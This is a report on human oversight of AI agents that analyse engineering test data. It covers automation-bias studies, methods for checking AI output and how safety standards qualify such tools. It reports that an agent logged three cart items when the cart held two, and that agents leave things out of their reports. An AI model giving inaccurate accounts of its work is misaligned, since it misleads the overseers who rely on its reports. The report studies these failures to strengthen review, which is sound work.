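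The group that received erroneous recommendations on three of the six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Both groups received sound recommendations on the other three cases. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, they lowered scores on the three affected cases by about 28 points.

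The comparison group received correct advice, though, rather than none, so some of the gap comes from help that the other physicians did not get. The trial therefore does not show that those physicians would have done better without ChatGPT.

The task in a study of pathologists was closer to a test verdict, because the experts had to judge whether a value was above or below a limit of 25%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made 560 such assessments with AI support and switched to the other side of the limit to follow the AI in 67 of them. In 29 of these cases they corrected a mistake, and in 38, about 7% of all assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but the estimates were further from the truth when reversals happened under time pressure.

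Engineers can go back to the measurements or repeat a test, so they might do better than the doctors in these experiments. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and a 700-megabyte log is much harder to verify than a one-page case. Also, in the trial with 44 physicians, half of the recommendations in the altered set contained errors. A good agent will make far fewer errors, and a reviewer who has read fifty correct reports may be less alert when reading the next one.

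### Checking a finished data analysis

A reviewer of test data usually receives a finished analysis and must decide whether to believe it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave this job to ten marketing and sales professionals, who read descriptions of eight analyses written by Llama 3.1. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best reviewers earned a 75% bonus.

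Even so, the group did not consistently detect any of the flaws. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed, although noticing this requires no technical knowledge. Test engineers know far more about data than these participants, so the detection rates do not apply to them. But the same kind of flaw can occur in test data analysis, for example when an agent reads only ten of twelve pressure files.

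People who know agents well also have trouble checking their work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that used a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart held only two.

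The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the third study, participants found errors faster with the display, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Reviewers in quite different studies found omissions harder to catch than other errors. Virk and Liu's participants spotted faulty logic more often than missing elements. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, or 44% of the errors overall. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

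If the reviewer in the earlier example caught 44% of the 30 wrong reports each year instead of 70%, about 17 would go undetected instead of 9. The 44% rate can't be assumed to hold for engineers, but it makes 70% look optimistic.

Human reviewers also miss most errors in work by other humans. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 journal reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly. So reviewers miss errors in AI output partly because reviewing is hard. Agents make it harder by producing more material, in prose that gives few signs of doubt.

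### Forming a view before reading the report

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) proposes a theory of what happens when safety engineers review hazard analyses drafted by AI. The draft influences which failures the engineers think are worth considering. Siddique estimates that they then spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking what the draft contains, which leaves less for finding what it lacks. If they find something new, they may doubt it because it was not in the draft. Siddique argues that these effects multiply.

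A numerical example shows how much this could matter. An engineer working alone finds 70% of the problems in a test campaign, and an agent finds 40%. If they work separately and their misses are independent, together they find

1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 82%

If the engineer reads the agent's report first, and each of the three effects lowers the engineer's detection rate by a fifth, that rate falls to 0.7 × 0.8³ = 36%. Together they now find

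1 − 0.64 × 0.6 = 62%

This is less than the engineer would have found alone. The numbers are invented, and Siddique also assumes the effect sizes instead of measuring them.

Experiments support the theory only in part. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and others saw the suggestion first. Physicians were counted as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. With written explanations from an LLM, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's suggestion first, but final accuracy was about the same in either order.

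Wrong suggestions did these physicians little harm overall. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author explains that experts can test an explanation against what they already know. That may be so, but the physicians identified only 11.5% of the conditions without help, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to overturn. There would be more for a test engineer who is usually right.

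*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which it also made no dramatic difference whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. In both cases, doctors diagnosed better than with conventional resources alone.

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's does not always stop reviewers from abandoning it, either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They recorded an answer, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, and could change their own. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the correct answer.

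On this evidence, forming a view before reading the agent's report is worth doing, but mainly because it leaves a record. If an engineer has plotted the 24 pump pressures and noted "falling in every run of campaign 2", a colleague can later see that the report changed the engineer's mind, and ask why. Forming a view first takes most of the time the agent was supposed to save, so a team may have to reserve it for severe failures and a random sample of the rest.

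### Links to the raw data

The physicians' overall accuracy in that study rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the assistant, and the sources helped them decide when to believe it. The assistant was right on 93% of the questions where most of the physicians judged that a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others.

Physicians were more likely to give up a correct answer when the assistant's wrong answer seemed well supported. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when a source seemed to support it. The mistakes were the assistant's own, not planted, which makes the result more realistic, although 48 cases is a small sample. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the wrong answer, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

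A link to a log entry could have the same effect on an engineer. The entry for the new shaft seal is genuine, but it makes "the seal is leaking" look better supported than it is. Reviewers can ask whether the linked record would look the same if the stated cause were wrong, in which case it is not evidence for that cause.

Links work better when the reviewer can explore the whole record. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a research paper that described an AI agent's data analysis, then gave eight people one hour to find them. Four had the paper and the agent's code. The other four also had the agent's saved records and an audit agent, a second AI that could search the records, trace a claim to its origin and rerun an analysis.

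| | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people, and the researchers were testing their own system. Some of the reports that matched no planted error may have identified real problems. The study also cannot separate the effect of the records from that of the audit agent.

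A companion experiment that used AI auditors instead of people suggests that an auditor's accuracy depends heavily on the records. An AI auditor identified altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it could search the well-organised records, but only 0.27 when it had just the report. On another system's records, auditors often missed an inflated figure because the summary pointed to a different file that held the true value. On a third system's records, no auditor noticed that a report had left out a warning about how the results were obtained.

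For a test bench, links should therefore lead to the original measurement files and notes. The participant with the shopping cart followed the evidence as far as the agent's log, but that log was wrong.

### Recomputing selected numbers

An engineer can recompute every number in a short report but not in a long one. *It's like a rubber duck that talks back*, a 2024 interview study, reports that one participant tried to verify everything in AI-assisted analyses but found this "not always possible or feasible".

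Random spot checks are weaker than they seem. If a report has 40 numbers and one is wrong, recomputing five at random has a 12.5% chance of including it. If three are wrong, the chance of including at least one is

1 − C(37,5) / C(40,5) = 34%

It is better to recompute the numbers the decision depends on. For the pump, these are the lowest pressure and the number of runs it came from. Recomputing only those two would have revealed the problem with the 50.7 figure.

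*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how AI reviewers, rather than people, choose what to check. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received drafts about company accounts and a tool that showed one line of the accounts at a time. In one experiment, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line exposing the error. It missed errors because it had not looked up such a line. In almost every review, it checked either everything or nothing, depending on the costs stated in the prompt.

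The experiment did not study engineers, but if they behave similarly, a general instruction to "spot-check the report" will leave some reports entirely unchecked. A list of the numbers to recompute, with a space for each result, would avoid this.

### Planted errors as a test of vigilance

Few workplaces outside airport security and radiology know how often their reviewers miss something. A team can measure this by planting errors in some reports, but it needs to plant many to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is 46% to 88%.

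The kinds of errors planted in the reports matter as much as the number. Wrong units are easy to plant and fairly easy to catch, so the team should also test more dangerous errors by leaving out alarms and runs and by adding plausible causes that nobody measured. Some reports should have no planted errors, because otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.

The team should also count what reviewers do, not only what they notice, and should not treat an error as caught if the engineer had doubts about the report but signed it. The experts in *EduPanel* usually agreed less with planted errors than with correct ratings, but they changed their own ratings about as often in both cases (21% of the time for planted errors and 17% for correct ratings).

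Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but none of these studies tested this over weeks or months of routine work.

### A second reviewer

If a journal reviewer finds 29% of major errors, two reviewers working independently would together find about half (1 − 0.71² = 50%), or fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. The second reviewer should therefore finish reviewing before reading the first one's comments.

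An AI system can serve as an additional reviewer. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, created by deleting information from a paper. The benchmark did not count false alarms, and pooling the output of many systems probably produces a lot of them.

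People and AI reviewers seem to complement each other better than two AI systems would. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared four versions of a Claude agent with human reviewers on 72 data analysis projects. The agents were good at finding errors in code and invalid methods, which people often overlooked, while people were better at judging whether the interpretation made sense. The problems found by the agents hardly overlapped with those found by people. When test-bench data is analyzed, an AI reviewer could check the queries and calculations, and an engineer could concentrate on the stated cause and on anything the report leaves out.

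*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and a human auditor agreed on 86%. A third check of the disagreements found that both had made mistakes, so a disagreement is a reason to recheck the data, regardless of who seems more qualified.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score may help if it is better designed than the one at Westermo, which engineers found hard to interpret. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, along with a confidence rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was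 the average of scores from three LLMs from different families.

Physicians given these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Few other remedies have evidence from a randomised trial, but the benefit could be small, and the trial does not show which of the cues produced it.

The other models were probably better at detecting errors written by researchers than they would be at detecting an LLM's natural mistakes, because models often make the same mistakes. If a shared mistake gets a green light, a reviewer could check it less carefully than if there were no light. Before relying on such a score, a team should test it on its own past reports to see how often green ones were wrong.

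A model's visible reasoning is not a sufficient check either. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that it can encourage people to defer to the model.

### Strain and loss of skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and need to supervise it while it works. Such supervision is also demanding. Participants in the browser study wanted to do other things while the agent ran, and several found it hard to resume following its work afterwards. One said, "You sometimes disassociate yourself while it's like working." The higher effort ratings at Volvo may also mean that reviewing a summary on top of the usual work can be tiring.

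Siddique warns that managers who see an agent draft an analysis in minutes may cut the time allowed for the whole job. The engineer would then have less time to search for what the draft left out, which is the task the agent helps with least.

Over time, engineers may lose the skill they need to review AI output well. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* distinguishes losing a skill, never acquiring it, and learning it wrongly from a faulty AI. In testing, never acquiring it may be the most serious problem. Volvo's testers said that newcomers learn mostly through hands-on practice, because little of the knowledge is written down. If an agent handles the routine failures, newcomers lose much of that practice, and in ten years a company may have nobody who can recognise normal behaviour that a summary has listed as a fault.

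This worry is reasonable, but the effect has been little measured so far. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* reports that many of the warnings in that field come from opinion papers and surveys. It also distinguishes trainees who use an LLM just to get answers from those who use it for guided learning, which could strengthen their reasoning.

The less experienced of the two GKN engineers asked the agent for one step at a time. Virk and Liu found some support for this approach in a follow-up survey. When they divided the AI's text into clearly marked steps, eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with five of ten before. When they also listed alternative methods for every step, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because there was too much to read.

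A newcomer could use an agent in the same way on the pump data, predicting what each plot will look like and then comparing the prediction with the agent's result. Nobody has tested whether engineers who learn this way become better at finding faults. A company could test this cheaply by having its engineers diagnose a few archived failures without the agent each year and recording their scores.

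## What safety standards and regulators require

A company that wants an agent's report to replace an engineer's check may first have to qualify the agent as a tool. The amount of evidence required depends on what an error in the tool could do and on whether a later step would catch it.

A compiler, for instance, turns source code into the program that runs on an aircraft, so an error in it could put a fault into the product. Aerospace projects still typically use compilers without qualifying them, because they test the compiled program, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an information paper and not official guidance. A program that checks source code against coding rules cannot change the aircraft, but it can miss a fault, and if the team has dropped its manual check, later steps may not find it. The checking program may therefore need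 qualification even when the compiler does not.

In *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, Pothon (2013) explains that the committee behind the aviation rules wanted to encourage automated tools, as long as they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. This criterion is sensible but hard to apply to failure analysis while companies don't know how often their own engineers are wrong.

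### One triage agent under three standards

Suppose an agent sorts the failures from nightly software tests of a safety-critical controller, labelling each one as a known fault, a problem with the test set-up or a new defect. If the agent only advises, engineers investigate every failure and treat the label as a hint. If it replaces their review, they investigate only the failures labelled "new defect" and close the rest. Safety standards can classify the same agent very differently in these two uses.

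| Standard | Agent advises | Agent replaces manual review |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262-8, for road vehicles | TCL 1, no qualification | TCL 3, the most rigorous qualification |
| DO-178C with DO-330, for airborne software | No qualification | TQL-5, or TQL-4 in some cases |
| IEC 61508-3, second edition, for electronic safety systems in general | Class T2 | Class T2 |
| IEC 61508-3, draft third edition, at the highest safety impact | Evidence level 1 of 4 | Evidence level 3 of 4 |

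According to the chip maker Renesas, ISO 26262-8 covers the evaluation of a tool in clause 11.4.5 and its qualification in clause 11.4.6. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* describes the two ratings that the evaluation combines. One is tool impact, which is TI1 if the company can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce nor fail to detect an error in a safety-related item, and TI2 otherwise. A wrong "known fault" label could leave a defect in the brakes, so the agent gets TI2 in both uses.

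The other rating, tool error detection, is TD1 if the company has high confidence that something would prevent or catch the tool's error, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. For a tool with TI2, these ratings give tool confidence levels (TCL) 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and only TCL 1 needs no qualification, as itemis' *Tool qualification* sets out.

An advisory agent therefore needs no qualification only if the company can be highly confident that engineers would notice a wrong label. The trials with doctors cast doubt on this when engineers read the label first. If confidence is only medium, the agent is at TCL 2 and needs qualification, even though a person investigates every failure. The company has a better case for high confidence (TD1) if engineers record a cause before seeing the label.

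When the agent replaces the review, nobody examines the failures it closes, so TD3 is the natural rating. The company could try to improve the rating by having engineers investigate a random tenth of the closed failures. If a defect makes a test fail every night and always gets the same wrong label, the sample has a 65% chance of including it within ten nights and a 96% chance within thirty. This might support TD2, assuming that the engineers recognise the defect. A defect that shows up only once has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the argument does not work for intermittent faults.

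In aviation, a team has to qualify a tool if it uses the tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a process that DO-178C requires and does not verify the output. The required tool qualification level (TQL) depends on how critical the software is and on three criteria, which the tool vendor LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* lists:

- Criterion 1 applies if the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so that the tool could insert an error.
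- Criterion 2 applies if the tool automates a verification step and the team uses its output to justify dropping or reducing some other step.
- Criterion 3 applies if the tool could fail to detect an error within its intended use.

Objective A7-2 of DO-178C is that test results are correct and discrepancies are explained, which is the work of triage. If engineers meet this objective by investigating every failure themselves, the agent needs no qualification. If they rely on the agent's labels, criterion 3 applies and the agent must be qualified to TQL-5, whatever the level of the software. TQL-5 is the least demanding level, with 14 objectives compared with 76 at TQL-1, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software.

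Suppose the team also argues that it can skip part of its source code review because the agent examines every failure. This claim goes beyond the data the agent has checked, so criterion 2 applies, and the requirement rises to TQL-4 for software at levels A and B, the two most critical. Pothon explains that DO-178C relies on several verification steps as successive filters, and skipping the review removes one of them.

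IEC 61508-3 divides software development tools into three classes. *IEC 61508* (EL-Sayed, 2024), a presentation by the certification company UL Solutions, summarises them from clause 7.4.4. The output of a T1 tool, such as a text editor, cannot contribute to the executable software. A T2 tool supports testing or verification and can fail to reveal a defect, but cannot create one in the software. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, can introduce errors.

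The triage agent is a T2 tool in both uses, because the class depends on what the tool does and not on who checks it. The same clause also requires the company to assess how far it relies on each T2 or T3 tool, and this assessment differs between the two uses. EL-Sayed criticises the scheme because it requires no risk analysis for T1 tools, even if their errors could affect safety, and does not scale the requirements for T2 and T3 tools to the safety level of the product.

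The draft third edition, as EL-Sayed presented it in November 2024, is closer to the automotive approach because it also rates the chance of catching an error. At the highest safety impact, an agent needs evidence level 1 if an engineer checks its label directly against the log, which earns the best detection rating, and level 3 if nobody checks. At level 3, the draft highly recommends evidence of how the developer specified and verified the tool, which would be hard to obtain for a commercial LLM.

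Most of these summaries come from companies that sell tools, chips or certification services. A team making a formal classification has to work from the wording of the standards.

### Why an agent fits these rules badly

A deterministic tool that labels a log correctly in a qualification test will do so again if the tool and its environment stay the same, but an agent may not. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools. A team can still measure an agent's success rate, but DO-330's objectives include demonstrating that the tool meets its requirements.

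Of the four qualification methods that itemis lists for ISO 26262, three are difficult to use for a model that the company rents:

- Confidence from use needs a relevant operating history, which loses much of its value when the provider replaces the model.
- An evaluation of the development process needs details of training that providers mostly keep to themselves.
- Development under a safety standard would have to happen before the company buys the model, and commercial LLMs are general-purpose products.
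- Validation, which means testing the tool against the requirements of its intended use, is still possible.

Even ordinary software needs a long operating history to show that it is reliable. EL-Sayed calculates that it takes 3 million hours without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of no more than one per million hours. A single copy running day and night would need more than 340 years to collect those hours. The 3/k shortcut for an agent's reports uses the same arithmetic. EL-Sayed's calculation concerns software inside a product, and a tool may not need such a low failure rate.

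TQL-5 looks more suitable for an agent because it requires no evidence about the tool's development. The user must still specify what the tool has to do and show that it does this in the environment where the team will use it. A requirement such as "Every new defect receives the label 'new defect'" is easy to write, but no finite set of tests can prove that an agent meets it. A weaker requirement, such as 99% correct labels on a defined set of failures, is testable, but the certification authority would have to accept a 1% error rate.

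TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool can do, with details of its architecture. According to Pothon, a team that cannot supply this for a commercial tool can either add the missing evidence itself or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the claim that went beyond the data the tool checked. The second option is far more realistic for an agent, and it means keeping the other verification step.

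IEC 61508-3 also requires the company to qualify each new version of a tool. For a rented model, that would include every update by the provider.

A better approach may be to leave the agent unqualified and qualify a simple program that checks its output. The Forum for Aeronautical Software points to a question in DO-330's appendix that addresses this arrangement, in which a qualified tool verifies an unqualified one. In the triage example, the agent could propose that a failure matches known fault 212. A script would then close the failure only if the failed step, the error message and the affected signal all matched the stored record of that fault. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues apply the same principle when they require verified tools to do the engineering calculations.

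The script can still be wrong, because a new defect may produce exactly the same symptoms as an old one. But unlike the agent's judgement, the script will make that mistake consistently and follows a rule that engineers can read to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Tool qualification also leaves out the person who uses the tool. Siddique argues that it deals with whether a tool is correct and not with how its output changes an engineer's thinking, and calls for the qualification of whole workflows instead. The same AI could then pass in one arrangement and fail in another. Siddique describes four of these:

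- The AI writes an analysis and the engineer reviews it.
- The AI and the engineers work separately, and a lead analyst combines their findings.
- The engineer does all the safety reasoning, and the AI only formats and cross-references it.
- The engineer finishes an analysis first and then asks the AI for anything missing.

In Siddique's theory, the first arrangement most weakens the engineer's own search for problems. It is also the usual one for failed-test reports, including those at Westermo. To qualify a workflow for triage, a company could plant wrong labels and count how many its engineers correct under each arrangement. The standards would need to define a passing result, which is difficult when the result depends partly on how tired or experienced the engineers are.

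### Rules for physical test records

The aviation rules on tool qualification concern software. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) applies the objectives of DO-178C and DO-330 to airborne software, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* matches it as far as practicable. The tool clauses in ISO 26262-8 and IEC 61508-3 concern software tools used to develop electronic safety systems. An agent that compares pressures from a pump's endurance runs may be outside all of these rules and standards, even though a wrong comparison could be just as dangerous as a missed software defect. Some cases are less clear. For software that analyses flight tests, the Forum for Aeronautical Software refers readers to a separate answer in DO-248C, the supporting document for DO-178C.

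Other rules cover physical tests, and they mostly concern the test and its records rather than the analysis tool. In US aviation, 14 CFR 21.33 requires a company applying for design approval to carry out all inspections and tests necessary to determine compliance. The applicant is still responsible for any anomaly that an agent's summary omits.

The US nuclear rules in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 are more specific about records. Criterion XI requires the organisation to document test results and evaluate them to make sure the test requirements have been met. Under Criterion XVII, a test record must at least identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the results, whether they were acceptable, and the action taken on any deficiencies. In the first pump example, the technician's note about the vibration alarm would be part of such a record, and a report by an agent that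 never opened the note could not replace it.

US device regulations have incorporated ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, since February 2026. Clause 4.1.6 of the standard requires manufacturers to validate software used in their quality system before its first use and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort proportionate to the risk. A manufacturer that uses an agent to judge endurance tests of infusion pumps would therefore have to validate it for that purpose, although the clause does not prescribe a success rate. This suits an LLM better than DO-330 does, because the manufacturer can choose statistical tests and justify the number of cases by the harm that an error could cause.

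### Guidance written for AI

Most new guidance on AI and safety concerns AI inside a product, such as a camera system that helps an aircraft land. An agent in a test laboratory is not part of the aircraft, but its work can affect whether the aircraft is allowed to fly.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on both. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* outlines the agency's plan for 2024 to 2027, which includes a third issue of its concept paper on AI, a rulemaking task called RMT.0742, and separate work on trustworthy AI-based tools. The work on tools is the most relevant to test analysis. Waller's examples of AI in aviation include help with troubleshooting in aircraft maintenance, which resembles failed-test diagnosis. The agency's trustworthiness assessment also covers the risk of de-skilling.

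EASA published its first regulatory proposal under RMT.0742 on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). It sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular parts of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). It had not appeared by the end of April 2026, when EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* listed only one proposal for the year, on aerodromes. A manufacturer that wants to use an agent on certification evidence should therefore ask the authority early which evidence it will accept.

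A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been writing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for aeronautical products that contain AI. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in the safety-related systems of production road vehicles. Both deal mainly with AI built into the product, so neither can be used as written to approve an agent that explains why a brake test failed.

More general guidance comes closer to covering the analysis of test data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI used to design and develop safety functions. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, describes a successor, the TS 22440 series, that also mentions using AI to verify safety functions, which could include analysing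 test results. Siddique notes that Annex C of the first part addresses the qualification of AI tools. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026.

NASA's software engineering handbook now has a topic on AI, which defines an agentic system as one that plans, uses tools and acts autonomously within defined authority. Under its policy statement, projects that incorporate AI should apply software assurance practices. This guidance is useful for setting an agent's permissions, but good software assurance does not by itself show that a diagnosis is right.

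The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint considerations on AI in September 2024. The precautions they call for depend on the consequences of a failure and on how autonomously the AI works. By that logic, a triage agent that closes failures needs stronger evidence than one that only advises. Companies and laboratories are also trying LLMs on safety documents. The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that drafted a chapter of a nuclear safety analysis from a single source of engineering data. The project succeeded in connecting the tool to that data, but this does not show that the chapter is complete.

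Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the system. These are good requirements for a test analysis agent, but they would not normally apply to one by law.

An AI system is high-risk under the Act mainly in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs a third-party assessment. The second is when its intended use is on the Act's list, which includes recruitment and the management of critical infrastructure. An internal agent that explains failed pump tests is not a component of the pump, and test analysis is not a listed use. If the company later built the agent into the pump's control system to decide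 when the pump should shut down, the agent could become a safety component, which could make it high-risk.

The EU AI Act affects aviation mostly through the sector's own rules. The terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, describe the task as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. What EASA eventually requires of AI tools will therefore matter more to an aircraft manufacturer than the Act's wording.

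### NASA's doubts and the replies

Test results often become evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Some researchers have proposed using LLMs to write parts of these arguments or to find "defeaters", reasons why an argument might be wrong. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025), safety researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center, looked for scientific support for these proposals and concluded that the studies had not shown that these uses work.

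They found 14 relevant works, eight of which evaluated how well the method worked. Four of the works tested an LLM's knowledge of the notation used in assurance cases. The answers are in manuals on the internet, so a good score is weak evidence that the model can build a sound argument. Six tested whether an LLM could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written. In one of these, the model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and it completely identified more than half of the defeaters in the human version.

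Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers published before the models' training cutoff, so the models may have been repeating them. The examples were also small and academic, and left out much of what a real certification involves. Both objections are fair, but a company testing an agent on failed tests can avoid these problems by using confirmed cases from its own private archive.

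They also argue that LLMs reproduce patterns without regard for the truth. As an example, they show a Google search on safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems. The AI overview confused these with personal protective equipment and recommended masks and gloves. Newer results have weakened this argument more than the rest of their case. GPT-5.5 scored 93% on TraceBench's newly simulated recordings, which is hard to explain as repeating memorised examples, although models clearly still make confident mistakes.

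The argument that NASA's sceptics make about people has held up better. Supervising an LLM is a different task from writing an analysis, and they point out that nobody knows how well safety engineers do it. Evidence that people make errors is therefore not enough to show that automation will help. The performance of the whole system, including the person, is what matters. Siddique, who is more open to using AI, agrees on this point.

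Graydon and Lehman also doubt the savings, because most of the effort in safety work is thinking and an LLM mainly saves typing. They suggest comparing LLMs with other aids as well as with unaided people. If LLMs have learned common defeaters, a checklist of them might help an engineer just as much. For failed tests, the equivalent would be a script like the one that could flag every Alstom log with a duration of zero. An agent that outperforms unaided engineers but not engineers with such a script does not justify its risks. Graydon and Lehman conclude that LLM-based tools for assurance arguments remain "experimental".

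Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) of the University of York asked in *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* whether "fast but flawed" analysis could still be useful. They set up a version of GPT-4 to read a short description of a system and draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a larger one. They ran it 15 to 20 times on each of four systems, including an aircraft's wheel brakes and its cabin air supply.

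The model usually needed five to ten attempts at correction, and the result could still be wrong. Its errors also changed between runs. In one recurring mistake, the model treated a failure as requiring the loss of both air-conditioning packs, when losing either one was enough. If each pack had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, independently of the other, the true risk would be about 1 in 500, but the model's diagram would give 1 in a million.

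Even so, most users in the research group preferred correcting the model's draft to doing the analysis by hand. Clegg (2024), in *Why was FLAGPT making errors and should we blame the underlying mode*, estimates that a safety professional would do a better analysis but take three to seven times as long. This estimate is based on the researchers' experience, as they did not run a controlled comparison. They found that correcting the draft worked well as long as users were confident they understood the system, and that an unfamiliar design would be harder to check. The same difficulty is likely with unexplained test failures, which are often unfamiliar too.

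Other studies of hazard analysis found similar results. In studies that Siddique collects, 64% of LLM responses contained useful information, but about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 identified needed expert correction. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, found that a structured assistant with document retrieval required less effort from experts than traditional workshops and identified hazards better than an ordinary LLM. However, its results were less complete than those of experts working alone. Saving effort is not worthwhile if the assistant misses an important hazard, unless experts use the time saved to look for hazards it missed.

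Responding to the NASA report, Parasoft, which sells software testing tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer, argues that LLMs can usefully draft compliance documents if companies restrict them to verifiable sources. The restriction would help prevent invented evidence but not omissions.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, a talk given in collaboration with John Rushby of SRI International, asks whether AI would do any better. He distinguishes people who produce good arguments because they struggle from those who produce them despite the struggle. This distinction also matters for test analysis, because an engineer who spends a morning working out why a valve stuck may learn something that prevents the next failure, but would learn very little from converting file formats. It is therefore easier to justify giving an agent the file conversion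 than the diagnosis.

Bloomfield thinks that engineers should have to justify using AI for now, but that in future they may have to justify not using it. A company could reach that point much sooner for one task than for another, for example if blind comparisons showed that its agent missed fewer anomalies in routine pump tests than its engineers did.
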